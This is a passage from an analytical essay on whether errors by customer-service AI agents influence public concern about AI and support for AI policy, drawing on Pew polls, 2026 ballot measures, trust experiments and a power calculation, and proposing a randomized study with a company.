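Pew's measure of public concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous, and has hardly moved since. Customer-service agents that can issue refunds and change accounts spread mostly after that rise, so they are unlikely to have caused it. Their errors could still have kept concern high when it would otherwise have fallen, but there is no sign of a separate effect in the trend.

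People's own experience with chatbots also seems more positive than the general mood about AI. In a Pew survey, 28% of US adults said using chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5% said it hurt. About half of adults use chatbots, so nearly six in ten users felt better informed and one in ten felt worse informed. If errors were the main reason for pessimism, more users would probably have said that chatbots left them worse informed. However, the question covered tools people choose to use, and customers seeking a refund don't choose the company's support bot.

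Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, and they are more pessimistic about AI. Of adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society. By comparison, 23% of those aged 65 and over use chatbots, and 37% of those over 50 expect harm. Young people may be more pessimistic because they have seen more mistakes, or because they are worried about starting a career.

Fear of job loss probably affects opinion of advanced AI more than service errors do, at least in the US, where it was the most common fear in Anthropic's national survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. They were looking for messages that get people involved in AI governance, and what persuades people may differ from what already worried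 them.

In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can vote against a data centre for these reasons even if they have never used a chatbot or are happy with their bank's AI agent.

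Children's safety was another campaign issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists children's use of chatbots, job losses and electricity bills among the subjects that candidates of both parties raised. Poor customer service isn't on that list. Worries about children do concern how chatbots behave, but people fear that a child will trust a chatbot too much, not that it will fail at a routine task.

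Party politics also affects opinions about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Customer-service agents don't treat Democrats worse than Republicans, so the change more likely reflects who is in government than experience with those agents.

### From opinion to political support

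Frustration with customer service has so far changed only customer-service law. Neither California's AB 1609 nor New York City's proposed rule deals with the risks of advanced AI. Politicians can easily respond to angry customers without taking a position on superintelligence.

The experiments contain a little evidence of wider effects. People who read about an algorithm's mistake in disability benefits were less willing to apply for those benefits in their own state than people who read about a human's mistake. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants read about a failure in a police department's child-protection work, then rated how much they would trust a different department. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 if that department used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. But some participants might have trusted a person more with such sensitive work even without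 reading about a failure. The experiment also measured trust in an agency, not support for a law or candidate.

Opinion polls are poorly suited to detecting an effect that passes through so many steps. Suppose noticing failures correlates at 0.3 with a person's view of AI in general, that view correlates at 0.3 with their view of advanced AI's risks, and their view of the risks correlates at 0.3 with the policies they support. Each correlation would be respectable in social science. But if failures affect policy views only through this chain, the overall correlation is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. In a survey of 3,488 people, the size of Pew's, chance alone can easily produce a correlation that large. A survey would need about 11,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

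Even a survey that large couldn't establish whether chatbot errors change people's opinion of AI. People who already distrust AI may notice more of its errors, remember them longer or describe an ordinary delay as a failure. Some may also have lost work to AI, which could make them angrier at a chatbot and more likely to support restrictions on AI.

A company that is replacing staff with an agent could help settle the question. It could randomly assign similar customers to the agent or to an employee for several months, and have independent researchers ask both groups about AI's future and regulation without mentioning the company. Comparing everyone in the two groups would avoid relying on customers' memories of failures and would include people whose requests went well. Successes may also affect opinion, because an agent that usually handles requests well might make people more comfortable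 with AI or might convince them that AI will soon take their jobs.
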